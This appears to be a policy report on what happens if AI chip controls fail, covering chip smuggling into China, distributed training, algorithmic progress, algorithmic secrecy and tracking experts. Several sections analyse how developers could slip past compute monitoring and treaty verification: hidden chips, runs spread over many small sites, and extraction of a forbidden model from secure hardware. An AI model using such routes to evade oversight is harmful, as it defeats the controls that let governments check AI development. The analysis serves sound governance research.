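# If Chip Controls Fail: Algorithmic Secrecy, Tracking AI Experts and Other Policy Responses

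## What do chip controls do, and what would count as failure?

Chip controls are rules that steer or limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the supply, location or use of specialised AI chips. Researchers also call them compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power the chips supply. The best-known examples are the US export restrictions that began in October 2022 and limit which AI chips Chinese organisations can buy. Other examples are domestic rules that apply only when training an AI model takes more than a set amount of compute, and proposed treaties under which inspectors would check compliance by finding and monitoring chips.

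All of these depend on the assumption that building a very capable AI system takes a great many chips and that governments can find out who has them. If that becomes less true, much of AI policy will need another basis. The two substitutes discussed most often are keeping AI methods secret and tracking the people able to improve them.

### The inputs to AI

A developer builds an AI model from three technical inputs. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, images and computer code. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Compute is the calculation required, which researchers count in single arithmetic steps called FLOP. Training produces a long list of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

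*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth input, the people who combine the other three. This input is easy to underrate. Researchers already had roughly the data and compute needed for the Transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, but they lacked the idea.

The inputs can also substitute for one another. When methods improve, which the field calls algorithmic progress, a developer can reach a given capability with less compute. Even so, Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because more compute reliably improved performance, at least on the measure that training optimises, although particular skills were harder to predict.

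### Why policy settled on chips

To be a good place to intervene, compute must be practical to govern as well as important. Sastry and colleagues, whose paper is the usual reference for this argument, say it is practical to govern because of four properties.

Large-scale training is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size that Amazon's cloud business has announced, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and it needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds them can stop others from using them, and capacity used by one person is unavailable to everyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Chips are quantifiable too, because an official can count them and look up their speed and memory.

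Finally, very few firms can make advanced AI chips. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. Taiwan's TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a handful of factories still produce nearly all high-end AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs on the same properties:

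| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy. Still, the ratings reveal a problem with the two substitutes for chip controls, because they target algorithms and people, which the standard argument for chip controls rated as harder to govern than chips. Better measurement would not remove a further difficulty with controlling talent, which is that people, unlike chips, have rights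 to privacy and to freedom of association and thought that properly limit what a state may do.

### Three jobs

The most discussed purpose of chip controls is to deny capability to rivals. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightens and loosens these controls over time. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption that officials would refuse a licence for China to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

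The US tightened its controls in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world if they provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Secretary saw a heightened risk that buyers would divert them. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for firms from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, including chips they only rent.

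A second use of training compute is to trigger domestic rules. Regulators cannot examine every AI model, so they need an easy way to pick out the few that deserve attention, and training compute lets them do this before a model exists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the government of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

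A threshold that high exempts nearly everyone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million in cloud computing, though the chip speed and hourly price they cite imply about $500 million. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that several compute-based regulations are now in force.

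The remaining job of chip controls, verifying international limits, is so far only a proposal. Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Barnett, drawing on a draft international agreement, describes how this could work for a ban on training above some threshold. States would move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices or inspectors would check that the chips weren't used for forbidden training. Officials would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to these centres. The agreement would also restrict research that made the threshold easier to evade, so even this chip-based scheme includes some control over algorithms and the people who develop them.

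The scheme targets training because training is the easiest step to detect. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters, and no one yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone.

### What failure would mean

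The question of what to do if chip controls fail comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a list of about 400 research questions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Barnett and Scher ask what researchers, the US government and AI developers should do differently if compute governance is not viable. They give two examples, controlling algorithmic secrets and tracking relevant human experts, but do not develop either one there. They ask because much AI governance research and regulation assumes that compute is useful for governance, and priorities would have to shift substantially if that turned out to be false.

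Failure means something different for each job. For denial there are at least two tests. The January 2026 rule sets conditions meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a relative test. Barnett and Scher ask whether the US government can keep uncooperative foreign actors from getting enough compute to have dangerous models at all, which is an absolute test. If a rival stayed two years behind, denial would keep passing the relative test but would fail the absolute one about two years after American firms first built a dangerous model.

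Domestic rules fail when the models that worry regulators appear below the threshold or on hardware regulators do not know about. The first problem has always existed to some extent. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, so a rule written for large general models would not cover a dangerous specialised model of that size. Regulators can lower a threshold, and Sastry and colleagues want them to review it at least every year. But each reduction catches more harmless work, and eventually the rule no longer separates the models that worry regulators from the rest. Hidden hardware is harder to address by redrafting the rule. Rahman points out that enforcement would be ineffective if developers could conceal the machines they train on.

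Verification has the most demanding standard, because it can fail even when everybody complies. A state that has declared all its chips must still convince a suspicious rival that it has no others, including in military facilities it does not want the rival to enter. If it cannot, the rival has reason to keep a secret programme of its own.

One job can therefore fail while another still gets done. If Chinese firms learned to make competitive AI chips in volume, denial would be more or less over. An American reporting rule for American developers would work as before, and a treaty might survive if China joined it and let others monitor its factories, though inspectors would have more places to watch. If some state instead hid 50,000 chips, the American lead would barely shrink, but those chips could be enough for a large unmonitored training run. Barnett stresses that a ban can fail because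 of the absolute number of untracked chips, even if the great majority are easy to find.

Algorithmic progress also affects some jobs of chip controls more than others. Better methods make any fixed threshold less meaningful each year, but they help those with many chips as well as those with few. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect the most capable models to still come from a few actors with very large clusters, as long as adding compute keeps improving models.

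Chip controls can also be more or less viable within each job. Barnett and Scher describe a middle case in which dangerous capabilities need a great deal of compute at first and then quickly need less. Chip controls would work in that world for a while, but how long is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, warns that the largest training runs could become harder to detect within a decade if developers learn to spread training over many sites. It also reports Mueller's more sceptical view that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

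Nobody can say where on this scale the controls stop being worth having. Barnett concedes that the routes to failure have no clear points of no return, and recommends acting early for that reason. Acting early is especially important for algorithms, because no one can recall a method once it is public, while a government that restricts chip sales too late can still restrict the next generation of chips. So if secrecy is to replace chip controls, it has to begin while the controls still work, before anyone can be sure it is needed.

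### Aims that pull apart

Whether secrecy and tracking experts are good substitutes for chip controls depends on what the controls were for, and people disagree about that as well as about how to achieve it.

Some want to keep a national lead. In *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. US export policy has the same aim, and the January 2026 rule cites the country's technological superiority, although it relaxes the controls.

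Barnett and Scher want to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They think the default course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they consider an American race for dominance an unacceptable risk. They would prefer to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide and eventually use them. Verification can matter even to people who don't share their forecast, since Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Governments that would accept much weaker assurance, such as legal liability after the fact, have less at stake.

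Others want to keep research and models open. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has attacked the secrecy of leading developers' model weights and called for superintelligence for all. Goodman (2026) replies in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that control over compute is as powerful a tool of domination as secret weights, and that Meta has plenty of compute. Both sides object to concentrated power. Someone who shares this worry may see weaker chip controls as a gain and replacing them with secrecy as a step backwards. Heim and colleagues favour governing compute in many cases but accept that some things are better left ungoverned.

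People with these different aims would judge the same event differently. Suppose an American company finds a training method that halves the compute needed for a given capability, and keeps it secret. Those who want a national lead would call this a success. Those who want a worldwide halt would call it a partial success at best, because the method has not spread but the company can now build a more dangerous model under the same compute threshold. They would prefer that nobody had looked for the method. Those who want open research would object that outsiders can't check the result or build on it.

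Secrecy also creates a problem specific to the halt, because states that have agreed to stop must be able to see what one another's AI projects are doing. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether strong security at those projects would do harm by preventing this.

People disagree along similar lines about tracking experts. A government seeking a lead would want to know who the best researchers are to attract and keep them, for instance by changing its immigration rules. A government enforcing a halt would want assurance that those researchers, at home and abroad, were not doing the forbidden work.

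## How could chip controls stop working, and how far has this gone?

Chip controls can stop working because chips reach people who were not meant to have them, or because building a dangerous model no longer takes many chips. They also do little to control a finished model if someone steals or publishes its weights. Barnett lists fifteen ways controls could fail, including political ones such as states refusing inspection, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table gives his ratings for the main technical ones, with some of the other problems he expects each to worsen.

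| Route | Problems it aggravates (selected) | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that governments cannot track | Distributed training, falling compute needs | Difficult |
| New chip production that governments cannot track | Distributed training, falling compute needs | Difficult |
| Distributed training (over many sites) | Falling compute needs, release of weights | Difficult |
| Falling compute needs | Distributed training | Almost impossible |
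| New AI designs, and running models for longer | Refusal of inspection | Almost impossible |
| Release or theft of a dangerous model's weights | Failure of limits on research | Almost impossible |

Barnett gives no method for these ratings, so they are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern makes sense. He rates refusal of inspection as reversible because a government can change its mind. Hidden chips are physical objects that someone could find, given enough political will. Most of the "almost impossible" ratings, however, go to knowledge and copied files.

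Failures that look tolerable separately can be serious in combination. For example, ten thousand hidden chips are a minor problem if training a dangerous model takes a hundred thousand, but they are enough if training methods become ten times as efficient.

### Chips reaching China

Smugglers have moved a lot of American chips into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that they had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

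The researchers estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud firm Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. The researchers then discounted the total for allegations that may be wrong and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000.

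The two results agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. The detection rate is also close to a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10% or 80%, the total would be very different, and the researchers say they cannot tell from the evidence which is closer.

Trade records also suggest large flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that on 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

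At 40% of their rated speed, 660,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in under five days. Nobody could use the smuggled chips that way, because they belong to many owners at many sites. But they would be a serious problem for a later treaty. Barnett points out that they may leave no formal records, and because reselling them is legal inside China, the Chinese government may not know where they all are either.

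Licensed sales have been smaller and much less steady. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier US rules, and Epoch AI estimates that China bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the US began requiring a licence in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, and the January 2026 rule set the other terms. Shipments then stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by 18 November, even though it had US approval. US export policy is therefore not a reliable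 indicator of how many chips China is legally buying at a given moment.

Chinese firms could also rent American chips in other countries, which US rules generally permitted until the November 2026 rule began to require licences. Morrison Foerster gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 H100s, enough for just under 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40% utilisation. The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so an operator cannot avoid it just by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it is too early to say how much the rule will change.

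The remaining source is China's own production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and its chips are far more powerful. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute. Huawei's best current chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

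Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Much of its production so far has relied on foreign memory and processors that it stockpiled or smuggled, and the researchers expect the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

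Chip controls are still working if the aim is to keep China well behind the United States in computing power. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, and rates Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The controls are already much less effective at keeping China's total compute below the amount needed to train a dangerous model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that total by counting chips and again by counting workloads. Both estimates fall between 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and at least the first includes rented foreign capacity. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only a small part of that, so export controls would not keep China from building a model of that size if such models proved dangerous.

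### Training over many sites

Proposals to inspect AI training usually assume that large runs happen in large buildings. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps before averaging the results. The groups exchange much less data, so they can be far apart.

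Developers have legitimate reasons to spread training across sites. A single power grid may not be able to supply the next generation of training runs, and Rahman cites a study that found it feasible to link 23 large data centres along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Regulators could still easily spot facilities that large, but they would find it harder to detect a run spread over many sites that are each too small to stand out.

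Rahman built a simulator to test whether developers could train a model across many small sites. He concludes that such distributed runs could exceed every existing or proposed training-compute threshold, though the cost rises steeply with size. At 10²⁵ operations, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. At 10²⁶, the hardware alone would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned central run using a fifth of the compute. One reason is that the separate copies of the model drift apart as their number grows. Another is that a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for much longer than is efficient.

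There is little evidence at that scale. The largest published run of this type that Rahman reports, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10²³ operations, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. He fitted his main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most sixteen copies of the model and extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. He also claims that distributed training can pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty he examines, which would take only about twice the computation developers have already shown. The claim about 10²⁶ is a projection, and he accepts that the exact figures above that level are very uncertain.

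How long a developer would be willing to train also matters. If a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips, better methods and more money and still finish with the better model. Rahman estimates the longest sensible run with the formula

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms of the growth factors. At current rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold) T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that cut growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be about two years. A treaty that succeeded in slowing AI would therefore make long, small, secret runs more worthwhile. The same delay would give inspectors and whistleblowers more time to find them.

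Rahman expects capping internet bandwidth or monitoring traffic to do little. He has more confidence in tracking chips, because a distributed training run needs more of them in total than a centralized one. He also recommends whistleblower programmes, conventional intelligence work, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Regulators could instead require smaller clusters to register, but Barnett warns that this makes monitoring harder and more intrusive.

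### Falling compute needs

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Published estimates range from 3 to 60, so most conclusions about how long chip controls can last depend on which estimate is used.

The lower estimates are more familiar. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated progress of about 3-fold a year for models released between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar figures. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about 3-fold for open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

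The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Rahman also work. It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date from 2023 to 2025. Depending on the details of the analysis, the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

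Much of the gap arises because the two studies measure different things. The MIRI figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Developers have put much more effort into these stages recently. The figure also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to match a level already reached. Unlike leaders, followers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can sometimes train on a stronger model's outputs. Catch-up is arguably the right measure for chip controls, since the worry is how soon others can build something that first took a giant cluster.

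But 60-fold may be too high. Newer models may score well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests. Many also do more computation when they answer, which offsets some of the computation saved in training.

Even the lower figures are less certain than their agreement suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says almost all the evidence points to a fall of several-fold a year, possibly ten-fold or more, but that the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a government trying to slow this progress would have to consider datasets at least as much as algorithms.

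How well thresholds work depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 3-fold progress a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a regulator could lower the threshold to match. At 60-fold a year, it would take about 3×10²², which is below the draft treaty's threshold for banning training and only just inside the range it monitors.

### A worked example with sixteen chips

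The draft treaty would let clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents go unregistered, so it is worth working out when a cluster of that size could train a model that is large by today's standards. Rahman lists sixteen H100s at 1.58×10¹⁶ operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Over a year of about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, they deliver

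1.58×10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 2×10²³ FLOP.

A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, somewhat more than the 6.6×10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, takes 500 times as much compute as is within reach. If compute needs fall by a factor of r each year, the model comes within reach after log 500 / log r years. The last column shows how much longer this takes if the treaty halves its limit to eight chips.

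| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait until sixteen H100s suffice | Delay gained by halving the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15.3 years | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 4 months |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2 months |

The 1.5-fold row uses Rahman's assumption for software progress under a treaty that restricts research. Slowing progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold adds almost ten years, while halving the permitted cluster adds eight months. This difference is a large part of the case for trying to control methods as well as chips, if controlling methods is possible.

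Memory limits may delay these dates. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, so a cluster this size could barely store and run one. Training it would take several times as much memory, because the chips must also hold the quantities used to update each weight. Better methods would therefore have to make capable models smaller as well as reduce the compute needed to train them. Some methods also save more compute on large runs than on small ones, so a small cluster may improve more slowly than the average rate suggests.

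The dates could also come sooner if a group linked several such clusters, trained for more than a year, or started from an open model instead of from scratch. The example shows roughly how sensitive the answer is to one poorly measured number and is not a forecast.

### Running models longer, and copying them

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, as current reasoning models do. Rahman notes that, within limits, extra compute here can replace extra compute in training. A threshold based only on training compute would then miss part of what makes a system capable, and Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

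This route weakens chip controls less than it first appears to, because a model that becomes dangerous only after an enormous amount of calculation may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. The industry is building for heavier use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity overall grew 2.6-fold. Barnett also raises the possibility, which he calls more speculative, of an entirely new AI design that needs far less compute. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is.

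If a model's weights are stolen or released, whoever obtains them doesn't have to train the model, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. If only a few people have the weights, the authorities might stop them spreading further. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, he thinks stopping their use could be effectively impossible.

Even a developer that wants to secure the weights will find it difficult, because normal training leaves many copies and intermediate versions on different machines. Barnett adds that a developer that wanted to keep a forbidden model could extract it from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

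US policy on model weights has loosened. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for certain model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule, which tightened control over renting chips, also formally removes the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The case that compute stays decisive

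Better methods help everyone, so falling compute needs do not by themselves give an advantage to people with few chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) concludes that the developers with the most chips are likely to reach new capabilities first.

By the time sixteen chips can train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, that model will probably be far behind the frontier. Someone who stays at sixteen chips gains only from better methods, while the leading companies also gain from more hardware. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* page, five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

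Using AI at scale also requires many chips. A thief with a small cluster can run a stolen model, but can't offer it to a hundred million customers or run a hundred thousand copies on engineering problems. If economic and military strength depend on using AI at scale, a country with a tenth of the compute remains at a disadvantage even when its models are equally good. For a government that wants to stay ahead, this is a strong reason to expect chip controls to remain useful through the 2020s, and Huawei's memory shortage makes it stronger.

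It is much less reassuring to someone who fears particular capabilities. A model that could help design a biological weapon is no safer because other people have better ones, and a few copies may be enough to do the damage. Pilz, Heim and Brown answer that the leaders will usually meet a dangerous capability first and can use the interval to prepare defences. The sixteen-chip example suggests that this interval could be nearly six years or only eighteen months, and shorter still for a group with more chips. Whether that is long enough depends on the danger, since a software company can fix a flaw in days but developing and stockpiling a vaccine has usually taken years.

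## How much would keeping algorithms secret achieve?

The leaders' head start lasts until others can build the same systems, which depends partly on whether they have the leaders' methods. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, and it is an algorithmic secret until someone publishes it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these secrets are so small that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal them.

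### The case that secrets matter more than chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability roughly 3-fold a year, with other improvements on top. Because the leading American companies had stopped publishing their advances, he expected them to accumulate gains that rivals could not see. If the companies protected their secrets, he thought the advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guessed that export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about 3-fold.

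He also thought that simply training larger models on internet text would soon stop working, and that American companies were inventing the methods that would come next. A rival without those methods would be stuck, however many chips it had. He forecast that without much better security, the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

That period ended in mid-2026, and there is no good public evidence of how much leaked. His estimate of what the secrets are worth is easier to test. At the rate of algorithmic progress he uses, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth two years of better methods, and a hundredfold advantage is worth four. So his estimate holds only if rivals cannot invent the methods themselves and the secrets last for years.

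### Could a rival invent the methods itself?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much compute it takes to develop a new method. He listed 36 innovations behind two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the compute for all the models the researchers had trained and to note the speed of their hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps.

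About half of the methods on the list could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s. About half could also have been developed under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The Transformer experiments took about 4×10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty would leave unregistered, could repeat them in under two hours. The same cluster could repeat the experiments for the method that took the most computation, a way of training models to predict several words at once, in just under two years.

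Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some needed many chips for a short time. For example, researchers tested one method of splitting a model across machines on hardware equal to almost 500 H100s. But a rival with few chips has little use for methods of running large clusters.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow a rival state's algorithmic progress. This also limits what secrecy can achieve, since a state that can invent methods has less need to steal them.

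This result has several limitations. Published papers leave out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of compute. Many papers also test an idea only at small scale, and others then spend the compute needed to confirm that it works in a large model. The list covers only pre-training, and it excludes any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has not published, which are the ones secrecy would protect.

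Algorithmic innovation also requires more compute than it used to. Among innovations that used a significant amount, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median such innovation will take 10²⁴ operations, or about five years on sixteen H100s. That much compute would be no obstacle for China, which already has millions of H100-equivalents.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

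A developer that can invent a method with few resources may not gain much from it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and adding published estimates for others brought the total to less than 100.

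Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design for processing text, at different model sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

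This is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had 29 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The exact multipliers are also sensitive to how they fitted the LSTM results. But when they varied the key difference by 25% in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the gains.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sort innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They estimate from published results that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word, reduced it by a factor of 7 to 11. Most of the compute-independent methods they reviewed reduced it by less than a factor of two.

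Their own experiments give weaker support. Two compute-dependent methods made a 50-million-parameter model less efficient and had little net effect on a 110-million-parameter one. The trend was in the expected direction, but neither method saved any compute. Three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, which suggests that the categories are less exact than their names imply.

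These results are compatible with Barnett's. The Transformer is the most valuable compute-dependent advance in both studies, and its inventors needed eight chips. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that compute-dependent methods can show only modest gains in small tests, so a researcher with few chips might find one and drop it. The most valuable secret may therefore be which ideas that can be tested with few chips still work in very large models. Learning this is expensive, but an employee could tell a competitor the answer in a few minutes.

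If an algorithm works best at large scale, keeping it secret matters most against rivals that already have large clusters, since no one else can use it fully. Secrecy does less to hold back small groups than one might expect. In a year, sixteen H100s can do about fifteen times the computation that Gundlach and colleagues treat as typical of a notable 2023 model, so a small hidden cluster can already get the full benefit of the Transformer. Only methods whose benefits appear at still larger scales would be out of its reach.

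### Do the leading companies have such secrets?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, the company that built the model, and the individual model. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

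Secret methods mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with company-specific and shared advances contributing about equally. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did.

It is less clear that the companies with the most to hide had an advantage. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the estimates for both OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to rule out no advantage. The estimated advantages also include the effects of good data and of using stronger models as teachers. For several closed models, the compute figures are estimates by outsiders.

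The results count against Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times, at least for the frontier up to early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the present because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which account for much of the progress since then.

### How long a secret lasts

Other researchers can learn a secret algorithm without stealing it. They may discover it independently, work it out from how a product behaves, or read about it when someone publishes it. They may also copy the product's abilities without learning the algorithm.

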